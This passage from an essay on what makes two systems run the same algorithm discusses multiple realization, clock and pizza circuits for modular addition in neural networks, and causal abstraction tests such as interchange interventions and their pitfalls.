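The zippering theorem would rule out such a case if its assumptions held, because it covers every layer being compared. The match would then come close to strong equivalence as Buller defines it. The evidence from brains falls well short of strong equivalence, since researchers have found partial matches for a few areas and can't follow every step.

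Successfully predicting a neuron's activity from a layer of a network shows only that the layer contains information related to that activity. The network may not use that information to reach its answer. For example, a layer might contain enough information about an animal's outline to predict how a shape-sensitive neuron responds, even though the network labels the animal by its texture. To find out which feature the network relies on, researchers have to change one feature and see whether the label changes.

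## When two mechanisms count as one algorithm

Two systems share an algorithm if they take the same steps, but whether their steps count as the same depends on the grain of the description, meaning how much detail it keeps. A child adding in decimal and a computer adding in binary both carry digits, but their steps match only in a coarse description. Philosophers were debating the grain of mental states decades before researchers trained neural networks to add.

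### Hunger in people and octopuses

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were one kind of physical state, any creature that can feel pain would need a body capable of that state. An octopus presumably feels pain, but its nervous system evolved separately from ours and has a very different layout. Putnam thought one clear case would refute the theory, such as a mammal and an octopus both being hungry but in different physical states. He proposed that mental states are functional states, defined by what causes them, what they cause and how they interact with other states. Different physical states could then play the same functional role, so hunger or pain could be multiply realized, just as an algorithm can.

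Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to every science above physics. Economists have laws about money, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. But money can be coins, paper, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque. To state the law in physical terms, a physicist would need an endless list of unrelated objects, and no law of physics covers them all. Fodor concluded that economics can have laws that physics can't replace, and that psychology can too, even if the creatures it describes have physically unrelated brains.

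If this is right, a difference in material doesn't stop a language model from sharing a mental process with a person. But the argument shows only that this is possible. It depends on the assumption that people and octopuses share hunger, and it provides no way to check whether a given person and a given machine add in the same way.

### Matching the grain

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that Putnam describes brains in much more detail than minds. People and octopuses share hunger only if one ignores nearly everything about it except that a hungry animal looks for food. A person may be hungry for a particular dish, or because it is noon, and an octopus isn't in the same state if hunger is described in that much detail. Yet when Putnam compares brains, he counts every difference in the tissue. If one describes minds and brains in equal detail, the mismatch may disappear,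 because mental states may then correspond to brain states at each level of detail. Bechtel and Mundale added that neuroscientists already work this way. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the cortex in the early twentieth century, gave corresponding areas in different species the same numbers, despite the visible differences between their brains.

A functionalist can reply that people and octopuses have different tissue, so the coarse brain state they share can't be defined by tissue. It would have to be defined as something like "whatever registers low energy and sets off a search for food", which is a functional description in a neuroscientist's vocabulary. This reply works less well for Brodmann's areas, which he identified by the appearance and arrangement of their cells. But mammals inherited their cortex from a common ancestor, so his maps support the objection for mammals and provide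 little evidence about octopuses or machines.

Functionalists can also deny that the choice of grain is arbitrary, because it depends on what one wants to predict. Any system that adds by carrying takes longer to add longer numbers. For that prediction, the child working in decimal and the computer working in binary run the same algorithm. But if each drops a carry when adding 27 and 35, the child gets 52, while the computer gets 60 or 58, depending on which carry it drops. Predicting these wrong answers requires knowing the base, so at that grain the algorithms differ. A claim that two systems run the same algorithm therefore needs to specify the grain.

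### Steel and aluminium corkscrews

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro instead count a function as multiply realized only if its realizers differ in the features by which they perform it. Shapiro had earlier used corkscrews as an example. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, since both metals are rigid enough. A corkscrew with two levers removes the cork differently from one that you simply pull, so only the difference in design counts as multiple realization. Polger and Shapiro think that few of the usual examples pass this test, and that the theory Putnam attacked is more defensible than most philosophers believe.

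A functionalist comparing people with machines can accept the demand without losing much. Suppose that a person and a machine both add by carrying digits, one with neurons and the other with transistors. If neurons and transistors differ only in the way steel and aluminium do, this isn't a case of multiple realization, but the person and the machine still share a process. The functionalist loses an argument against identifying mental states with brain states, but can still claim that a machine could add the way a person does.

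The demand also helps to separate weak from strong equivalence. Carrying digits and counting up pass the test because they differ in exactly the features that produce the sum, but they share only the function they compute. Two systems that differ only in ways that don't affect how they do the job are candidates for running one algorithm. Someone still has to decide which differences matter in this way, and the example of the forgotten carry suggests that this also depends on the grain.

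### Where the algorithm ends in a language model

Bechtel and Mundale's objection depends on being able to tell the levels apart. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds Marr's levels useful for language models but calls them a "leaky abstraction" because the choice of where to draw the line between two levels tends to need its own argument.

GPT-2 needed three attention heads to pick the right name in a sentence where similar models needed two. Ku and colleagues put a network's weights and units at the implementation level, so for them this could be only a difference in implementation. Someone else might reserve that level for the chips and count the weights as part of the algorithm, since they determine every step of the calculation. The extra head would then be a difference in algorithm.

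A functionalist can answer that the facts about a network don't depend on where a researcher chooses to draw the line between one algorithm and another. If a researcher says that the algorithm keeps track of which name has appeared twice, some part of the network either carries that information or doesn't. On this view, two researchers could draw the line differently, reach opposite verdicts from the same data and both be right. Their disagreement would be about which level of detail matters, and further measurements of the network wouldn't settle it.

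Something similar has happened in the debate over whether AI systems could be conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) extend Marr's scheme to five levels, from outward behaviour to an organism's interactions with its environment, and sort theories of consciousness by the level each treats as critical. In their illustrative calculations for current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how the evidence is read and how much weight each level gets. They warn that this range shows how much the result depends on the assumptions and isn't an estimate.

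### Euclid's algorithm by division and by subtraction

Computer scientists have looked for a definition of "the same algorithm" for reasons unrelated to minds. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no precise definition captures what people mean by the phrase. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. The familiar version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until a division leaves no remainder. The version closer to Euclid's text keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. For 1,001 and 2, both versions give 1, but the first takes two divisions and the second takes 501 subtractions.

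Euclid's algorithm can use either division or repeated subtraction, which gives the same result. Whether these two versions count as one algorithm depends on which operations are basic. Under Pylyshyn's rule about basic operations, they are different algorithms on a machine that can divide in one step, because the subtraction version replaces that step with a loop whose length depends on the input. But on a very simple machine that writes 5 as five strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the two versions disappears.

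Blass and colleagues also describe series of small changes that turn one algorithm into a quite different one, where it is hard to say which change produced a new algorithm. This is a problem for any strict definition of "the same algorithm". If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. So if no single small change produces a new algorithm, the definition has to count the very different algorithms at the two ends of the series as the same.

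Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same, and concedes that what counts as essential is subjective. Under the strictest choice, every program is its own algorithm. Under the loosest, all programs that perform the same operation are one algorithm, which amounts to weak equivalence. A later paper, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), calls the loosest choice far too coarse because it equates an efficient search with one that tries every possibility. The paper replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs that compute the same function, measured along chains of changes that preserve the function.

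Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, found that sameness comes in degrees in neural networks too. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates by counting or comparing, and built 100 networks to carry out each one. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Sun and Toneva then scored how hard it was to tell networks with different procedures apart by their internal representations, where 1 meant impossible. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups. The four sorting procedures are different algorithms at a fine grain and one algorithm at a coarser grain, and the networks' representations reflected both.

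### Two ways to add on a clock face

Sun and Toneva chose the procedures themselves. Modular addition is a better test of the dispute, because networks find their own way of doing it and researchers disagree about which algorithm they learn. In modular addition, the numbers start again at 0 when they reach a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 5 + 9 is 2. For a modulus of 59 there are only 3,481 possible questions, so a network can be tested on all of them. If two networks answer every question correctly, they are certainly weakly equivalent, and the only remaining question is whether they use the same algorithm.

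One method, the clock, places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With a modulus of 12, each number is 30° further round than the last, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. A network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and to add two angles it has to multiply coordinates:

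cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The other method, the pizza, averages the two points. The points for 5 and 9 are (−0.87, 0.50) and (0, −1), so their midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210°, halfway from the centre to the edge. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is again 2. Doubling also works when the midpoint is on the opposite side of the circle. For 11 + 3, which is also 2, the midpoint lies at 30°, directly opposite 210°, and doubling it also gives 60°. All the midpoints for the answer 2 therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the region around each such line forms a pair of opposite pizza slices. A network can find the right slice using absolute values, without multiplication, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

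The two methods score the possible answers differently. For inputs a and b, modulus n and a candidate answer c, the scores are

clock: cos(2π(a + b − c)/n)

pizza: |cos(π(a − b)/n)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/n).

Both are highest when c is the correct answer. But the pizza's score has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle. Here are four sums that all equal 2 modulo 12:

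| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 + 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every candidate scores zero. The pizza method therefore gives the same scores for 4 + 10, 3 + 9 and 1 + 7, though the answers are 2, 0 and 8. On other pairs the two methods choose the same answer, but anyone who can read the scores can tell the methods apart.

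### From one algorithm to several

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found the clock in a small transformer that had learned modular addition. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, starts to get new ones right. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues then proposed that networks use a generalized version of the clock for any mathematical group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The hours on a clock face form a group, and so do the ways of shuffling a deck of cards.

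Two later studies cast doubt on this. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) discovered the pizza algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks that had learned to combine shuffles, under the conditions Chughtai's team had used. They found that these networks relied on cosets, which divide a group into equal classes, rather than on the generalized clock. Many researchers had hoped for universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on related tasks converge on similar solutions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that this hypothesis now looked untenable even for a task this small.

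Zhong and colleagues trained two designs of network to add modulo 59. One had standard attention, which can multiply its inputs, and the other had constant attention, which always gives both inputs equal weight. Both designs learned to place the numbers on circles. In the constant-attention network, the scores of the correct answers depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula requires. On a scale where 0 means that this difference explains all the variation in those scores, the constant-attention network measured 0.17 and the standard network 0.85. When the researchers looked at one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

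Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some come close, and the pizza's signal for those pairs is weak. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacing. The spacing depends on a circle's frequency, which is the number of times you go round it when counting from 0 to 59. The three main circles in the network with constant attention had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that are 26 apart are almost opposite each other on the first circle, where the signal falls to 0.03 of its full strength, but the signal is 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. With a single circle, the network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly and failed completely at particular differences between the inputs. With three, it answered 91.4% correctly. The standard network reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't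 depend on the difference between the inputs.

### Exact and approximate remainders

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one split a problem into smaller ones. To find 8 + 11 modulo 15, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately, because 15 = 3 × 5 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1. Modulo 3, both numbers leave a remainder of 2, and 2 + 2 leaves 1. Modulo 5, they leave 3 and 1, which add up to 4. The numbers below 15 that leave 4 when divided by 5 are 4, 9 and 14. Only 4 also leaves 1 when divided by 3, so the answer is 4.

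Each list is a coset, and a wave can pick it out. A cosine wave that goes through five cycles between 0 and 15 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same height at 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. A unit that responds to the peaks of this wave detects one coset. Another unit, with a wave of three cycles, detects the other coset, and the network can add the two units' signals to find the number that both cosets contain.

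This works only if the frequency divides the modulus. No frequency above 1 divides 59, and 16 doesn't split into smaller factors without a common divisor. But a wave of five cycles over 16 numbers still comes close to repeating every three. For 8 + 11 modulo 16, the answer is 3. If the wave peaks there with a height of 1, its height is 0.92 at 0 and 6, 0.71 at 9 and 13, and 0.38 at 10 and 12. McCracken and colleagues call a set like this an approximate coset. Its members aren't equivalent, but the unit treats them similarly. One such wave hardly separates 3 from its nearest rivals, so the network needs to add more waves:

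| Frequencies used | Score for 3 | Highest score for a wrong answer | Wrong answers with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 and 6 |
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 1.41 | 9 and 13 |
| 5, 3 and 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 2 and 4 |

McCracken and colleagues prove that a fairly small number of frequencies is enough, even if one picks them at random. Suppose that one wants the correct answer to beat every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with a probability of at least ρ. It is enough to use m frequencies, where

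m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a 90% chance of a margin of one tenth, a modulus of 59 needs five frequencies and a modulus of a million needs only 13. The number of frequencies grows in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus n, or O(log n). The exact theorem also splits a problem into at most about log n parts, because a number can't have more factors than that.

At this level of detail, the clock and the pizza do the same thing. Each adds up waves at a handful of frequencies so that only the correct answer scores well at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard method for searching a network of connections, which is the same method whether the programmer stores the places still to visit in a linked list or a queue.

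McCracken and colleagues tested the account on networks with one to four layers and many settings. Networks without attention still got every answer right when their units were replaced with fitted waves. In transformers, the units in later layers also needed waves that depend on a + b, as in the clock. The number of frequencies grew roughly with log n across a wide range of moduli. The clear exception is a network that has a single hidden layer and doesn't learn its own representation of the inputs. It uses nearly every available frequency, of which there are 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or letting the network learn the representation sharply reduces the number, and the researchers say they don't know why.

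### Whether the clock networks were clocks

Later that year, several members of the same team went further, arguing in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the pure clock doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock and examined the first layer after attention. The network's states there formed a filled disc, which is the shape that averaging produces. Adding angles would have produced a ring, with one point for each answer. The network also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed much the same pattern.

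In one design, where the researchers kept the two inputs separate instead of adding or averaging them, the first layer's states formed a different shape, a torus, which is the surface of a ring doughnut. A torus preserves both angles, and flattening it in the right way produces the pizza's disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all of these networks learn either the torus or a simplified version of it.

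McCracken and colleagues had claimed earlier that clocks and pizzas are different circuits that share a template. If the supposed clocks were mostly pizzas, those networks share more than a template, but they are no longer evidence that two different circuits can carry out one algorithm.

The evidence is also more mixed than the conclusion suggests. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared where units respond most strongly, the networks with standard and constant attention differed only slightly. But when they used one of Zhong's original measures, which checks whether both inputs affect the scores in the same way, they called the difference "very strong". They also found that some first-layer units in the standard networks respond to a + b directly, as units in a clock network would. The standard networks may therefore use mostly the pizza algorithm, with a small and varying contribution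 from the clock algorithm.

Researchers dispute what happens in the middle of the computation, but they agree far more about the input representations and the output weights. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which both formed circles.

### A shared algorithm or a loose description

Any two networks that solve the same task share some description. Sun and Toneva point out that one can describe any network as a single step from input to output, and that the more a description leaves out, the more networks fit it. So the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem counts as an algorithm only if some good solutions don't fit it.

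Parts of the account rule out very little. Its definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on the size of the set. With a modulus of 59, the even numbers from 0 to 58 qualify because they are evenly spaced in steps of two, so a unit that reads the last binary digit of the answer would meet the definition. The logarithmic number of frequencies isn't distinctive either, since writing a number in binary also takes about log n digits and isn't an instance of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

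Later proofs suggest that the waves can vary a good deal. According to *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), idealized networks that use square waves instead of cosines also reach perfect accuracy as they get wider. A square wave is positive on the same run of numbers as a cosine, so it would presumably fit the template too. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that for an odd prime modulus, a wide enough network of cosine units gets any given sum right with near certainty for almost any choice of frequencies, even if they are all the same. McCracken and colleagues accept that a network can work with one frequency, but say that such solutions have small margins and that training rarely finds them.

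The template does exclude a stored table, which would need a separate entry for each of the 3,481 questions, and it excludes carrying digits. The best evidence on whether it deserves the theorem's name comes from moduli that the exact theorem can split. The number 66 is 2 × 3 × 11, so a network that followed the theorem exactly could use three kinds of wave, one for each factor. McCracken and colleagues found that networks of every design preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, and an account that mentioned only waves would give no obvious reason to expect this. But they also report that networks often learned just one such frequency, alongside others that fit no exact coset and that a network carrying out the theorem would not need. "Adding up waves of several frequencies" is a weaker claim, and it describes these networks at least as well.

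The wider claim is easier to refute. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. The support so far comes from two extremes: clock arithmetic, which has very little structure, and shuffles, which contain every other finite group. A network that learned a group between these extremes by another method would count against the conjecture.

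Damaging a modular addition network would show how detailed a description of its algorithm the evidence supports. The network in the table above adds waves of frequencies 5, 3 and 1 modulo 16. If a researcher silences frequency 1 and adds some noise, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 6 away from the correct one, so most mistakes should be off by 6. Without frequency 3 they should be off by 3, and without frequency 5 they should be off by 1. A network that used binary digits would tend to be off by 1, 2, 4 or 8, and a damaged lookup table could give any number. Clock and pizza networks would make the same kinds of mistake here, so they count as one algorithm for predicting wrong answers.

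The clock and the pizza differ in which sums they get wrong. On all three of these circles, numbers that are 8 apart lie exactly opposite each other, so even an undamaged pizza would fail on 4 + 12 and every other such pair, while a clock would get them all right. For predicting which sums a network can't do, the clock and the pizza are two algorithms.

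## How to test which algorithm a system runs

Networks that perform modular addition perfectly all give the same answers, so the dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms was about the networks' internal states. Researchers had full access to those states and still disagreed. To identify a network's algorithm, they first have to decide which internal states correspond to which steps. The most developed theory of how to do this is causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes it as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to carry out an algorithm.

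### Swapping one internal state

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. It may start with a + b or with b + c. Either way, it outputs 6 for (1, 2, 3).

An interchange intervention, the kind of swap that He and colleagues used to find circuits, can help tell these procedures apart. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 7) and records the state of a group of units. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), overwrites those units with the recorded state and lets the network finish. If the units carry a + b, the network adds 4 + 5 from the first input to 3 from the second and outputs 12. If they carry b + c, it adds 5 + 7 from the first input to 1 from the second and outputs 13.

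An output of 13 is ambiguous, though, because units that carry a + c would also produce it (4 + 7 + 2). A further swap, using a state from (4, 6, 8), removes the ambiguity:

| What the units carry | Output with the state from (4, 5, 7) | Output with the state from (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 13 | 15 |
| a + c | 13 | 14 |
| c alone | 10 | 11 |
| The whole sum | 16 | 18 |
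| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The right outputs in the first row wouldn't prove that the network had already added a and b, because units that still held the 4 and the 5 separately would give the same outputs. The experimenter can check by swapping smaller parts of the state. If one part holds a alone, swapping in that part from (4, 5, 7) gives 4 + 2 + 3, or 9.

Causal abstraction turns this into a general definition. It needs a mapping τ, which translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second mapping ω, which pairs each intervention on the network with one on the algorithm. The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N if

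τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

for every intervention i that the mapping covers. In the example, i inserts the state from (4, 5, 7), ω(i) sets the algorithm's a + b to 9, and both sides end with 12. In practice, researchers try a large sample of swaps and report the interchange accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

### Variables spread over several units

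One variable in an algorithm may correspond to several units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is yes for two circles and two squares, because both pairs match, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a moon, because both pairs are mismatched. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

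In a network built by hand for this task, one unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first two objects match, both units output zero; otherwise, exactly one is positive. So the variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to whether the two units have the same value.

When researchers trained a network on the task, they couldn't find separate groups of units for the two verdicts. They found the verdicts only after rotating the coordinates they used to describe the network's state. For example, suppose two units have activations p and q, where p + q depends on the first pair of objects and p − q on the second. Neither unit alone represents either verdict. But if the experimenter rotates the axes by 45°, each new axis corresponds to one verdict, and the experimenter can swap the value on that axis and rotate the axes back. Distributed alignment search finds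 such a rotation automatically by adjusting it to maximize interchange accuracy.

The trained network generalized, though some psychologists had argued that the task needs a symbolic system and that neural networks would fail to generalize on it. The swaps suggested that the network followed the steps the symbolic theories had proposed.

The result depends on allowing rotations, so Geiger and colleagues define carrying out an algorithm relative to a class of permitted mappings, and leave open which class to use. Philosophers had already shown that if every mapping is permitted, almost any physical system can be said to carry out almost any algorithm.

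### Rocks and walls that run programs

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. A few years later John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the right structure.

With the right labels, a rock can be described as running a program. A simple machine might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock lying in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states in four minutes. If we label its states in the first and third minutes A, and those in the second and fourth minutes B, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. A longer program only needs a longer list of labels. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability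 Test* (2013) quotes Putnam's theorem, which covers automata without inputs or outputs. This description of the rock has no inputs either, so nobody can give the rock a different problem and see what it does.

David Chalmers replied that the labels must also correctly describe what would have happened in other circumstances. The machine would have moved to A if it had started in B, but the labels on the rock's four actual states don't tell us what the rock would have done if it had started differently. Chalmers also required that separate parts of the machine's state correspond to separate parts of the physical system. An interchange intervention applies the first requirement in practice, since the experimenter creates the other circumstances and checks what happens.

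*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes an answer in the spirit of Putnam's argument. If people may define physical states in any way, including as long lists joined by "or", they can label the states that never occurred as well as those that did. Chalmers's demand therefore excludes the rock only if there is also a limit on how people may assign labels. Researchers have since encountered the same difficulty in experiments on neural networks.

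### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could list and test every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

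They first looked for circuits, the parts of the network that could compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each of its units. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543.

They also started from an algorithm and used interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

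The problem got worse in bigger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. This fits the idea that a more demanding task leaves fewer solutions, but the number of explanations didn't fall to one.

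These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network may compute the same thing in two places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its single input into two units and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either unit alone is enough to reproduce the output, so each passes as a complete circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. An experimenter can instead set the input to 0 and force the second unit to 1. The network then outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only the first unit predicts 0. Forcing the first unit to 1 refutes the explanation that includes only the second, and only the explanation that includes both units predicts both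 results correctly.

Such interventions may rule out many of the 85 circuits, but they don't overturn the result for the two different algorithms, since both had already passed interchange tests. Méloux and colleagues attribute this result partly to how researchers apply the theory of causal abstraction. A full abstraction must account for all the network's states, while the usual score covers only the units that researchers have matched to a variable.

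Larger models also have rival circuits, but it is less clear how much they differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters performed identical functions, which would mean they differ only in implementation. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, circuits from different but equally defensible analyses weren't interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of units in pretrained language models and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

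### When the mapping does the computing

Méloux and colleagues found too many explanations for a network that could do its task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something closer to Putnam's claim. If there is no restriction on the mapping, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that performs the task, provided that:

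- one could number the possible inputs, as one can with texts or digital images
- different inputs always leave the network in different internal states
- at every layer, some internal state would lead to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order.

These conditions are mild, and large language models come close to meeting them. The proof works because an unrestricted mapping can treat every internal state as a special case. For the network that adds three numbers, the mapping could contain an entry for "(1, 2, 3), with a + b taken from (4, 5, 7)". The entry would specify an internal state that makes the network output 12, whether or not the network ever adds a and b. The algorithm is then in the mapping, which is a lookup table like the one in Block's imagined machine.

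Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can learn such mappings in practice, using reversible neural networks as the mappings. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and the algorithm tracked the order in which the names appear. With a powerful enough mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task. The theorem assumes that the network can do its task, so it doesn't cover this result.

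In the task with two pairs of objects, simple mappings suggested that the two verdicts were easy to find in early layers and harder in the third. This difference disappeared with the powerful mappings, so a researcher who relied on them would have missed what looked like a discovery about where the network does its computation.

However, in one test by Sutter and colleagues, a mapping trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general correspondence between the network and the algorithm.

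### What a linear mapping assumes

The theorem doesn't apply to tests that allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. A linear mapping applies the same rule to every internal state, so it can't contain a list of special cases. For example, a rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable numbers, no matter how many inputs the experimenter tries.

Linear mappings also gave more sensible results. Sutter and colleagues followed one Pythia model through its training. With the most powerful mapping, the match to the algorithm was almost perfect from the start, long before the model could do the task. The linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. But it was sometimes more accurate than the model, so the mapping may also have done part of the computation itself.

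*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) separates limits on the form of the mapping from the requirement that both descriptions agree under intervention. Such agreement is informative only if the mapping is limited, and the limits need their own justification. Researchers who use linear mappings assume that networks store information along directions in the space of possible activations (the linear representation hypothesis).

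Many successful studies of language models rest on this assumption, but it has exceptions. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's length. The same symbol at different positions therefore lay along one line, and rotating the axes can't separate those positions. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable this way. If any do, researchers who test only linear mappings will tend to miss these cases.

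If researchers look for an algorithm in a network with a linear mapping and don't find it, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. Finding it is better evidence that the network does, but that result can also mislead.

### A carry that addition doesn't need

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tried to find an algorithm that no competent language model uses. This algorithm chooses "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

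A two-number example shows how a linear test can find this rule where it doesn't exist. Suppose the first number records gender, with −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second number controls the verb, which is plural if the number is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so their states might be (−1, −0.5) for the man and (1, −0.5) for the woman. The experimenter then does a swap along the diagonal between the two axes, moving the man's state to the woman's position on that diagonal. This adds 1 to both numbers, giving (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". The verb changes because the swap uses the difference in gender to change the second number, although the network itself doesn't connect the two.

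Sutter and Yao's team call such a connection a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear mapping produces one if the network has a direction that cleanly separates the inputs and another that controls the output, and if the groups of inputs are compact enough. Under stricter conditions, a rotation alone can produce one. They found the gender rule in Pythia using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates.

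The other example is more worrying because it looks like a real discovery. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. A natural hypothesis is that it carries digits. If so, taking the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 and inserting it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers couldn't find such a state with rotations, but the slightly more flexible mapping revealed one. Swapping it changed the tens digit, as expected if the model carries digits.

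Further tests suggested that this wasn't the model's carry. One direction separated the sums that need a carry from those that don't, a perpendicular direction shifted the answer by ten, and the mapping had combined the two. The researchers could also use the same information about carrying to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which doesn't fit the school method. When they deleted both directions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. Language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model never uses those directions. But a model that depended on them to carry would probably have lost more accuracy.

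The model may still carry digits somewhere else. The experiment shows only that successful swaps are not enough to establish that it does.

### Combining several tests

These results suggest stricter standards for claims about a network's algorithm. Researchers can report how accuracy changes as they allow more complex mappings, and repeat the test on an untrained network. If the untrained network also passes, the result comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network learned. Researchers can also fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on very different ones. The complex mappings failed this check when tested on new names. Finally, researchers can delete the states they have found and see whether the network can still do the task.

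None of these checks is decisive, but they fail for different reasons, so an explanation that passes all of them is more credible than one that scores perfectly on a single test. Méloux and colleagues recommend using several criteria on similar grounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also proposes evaluating such claims on five dimensions.

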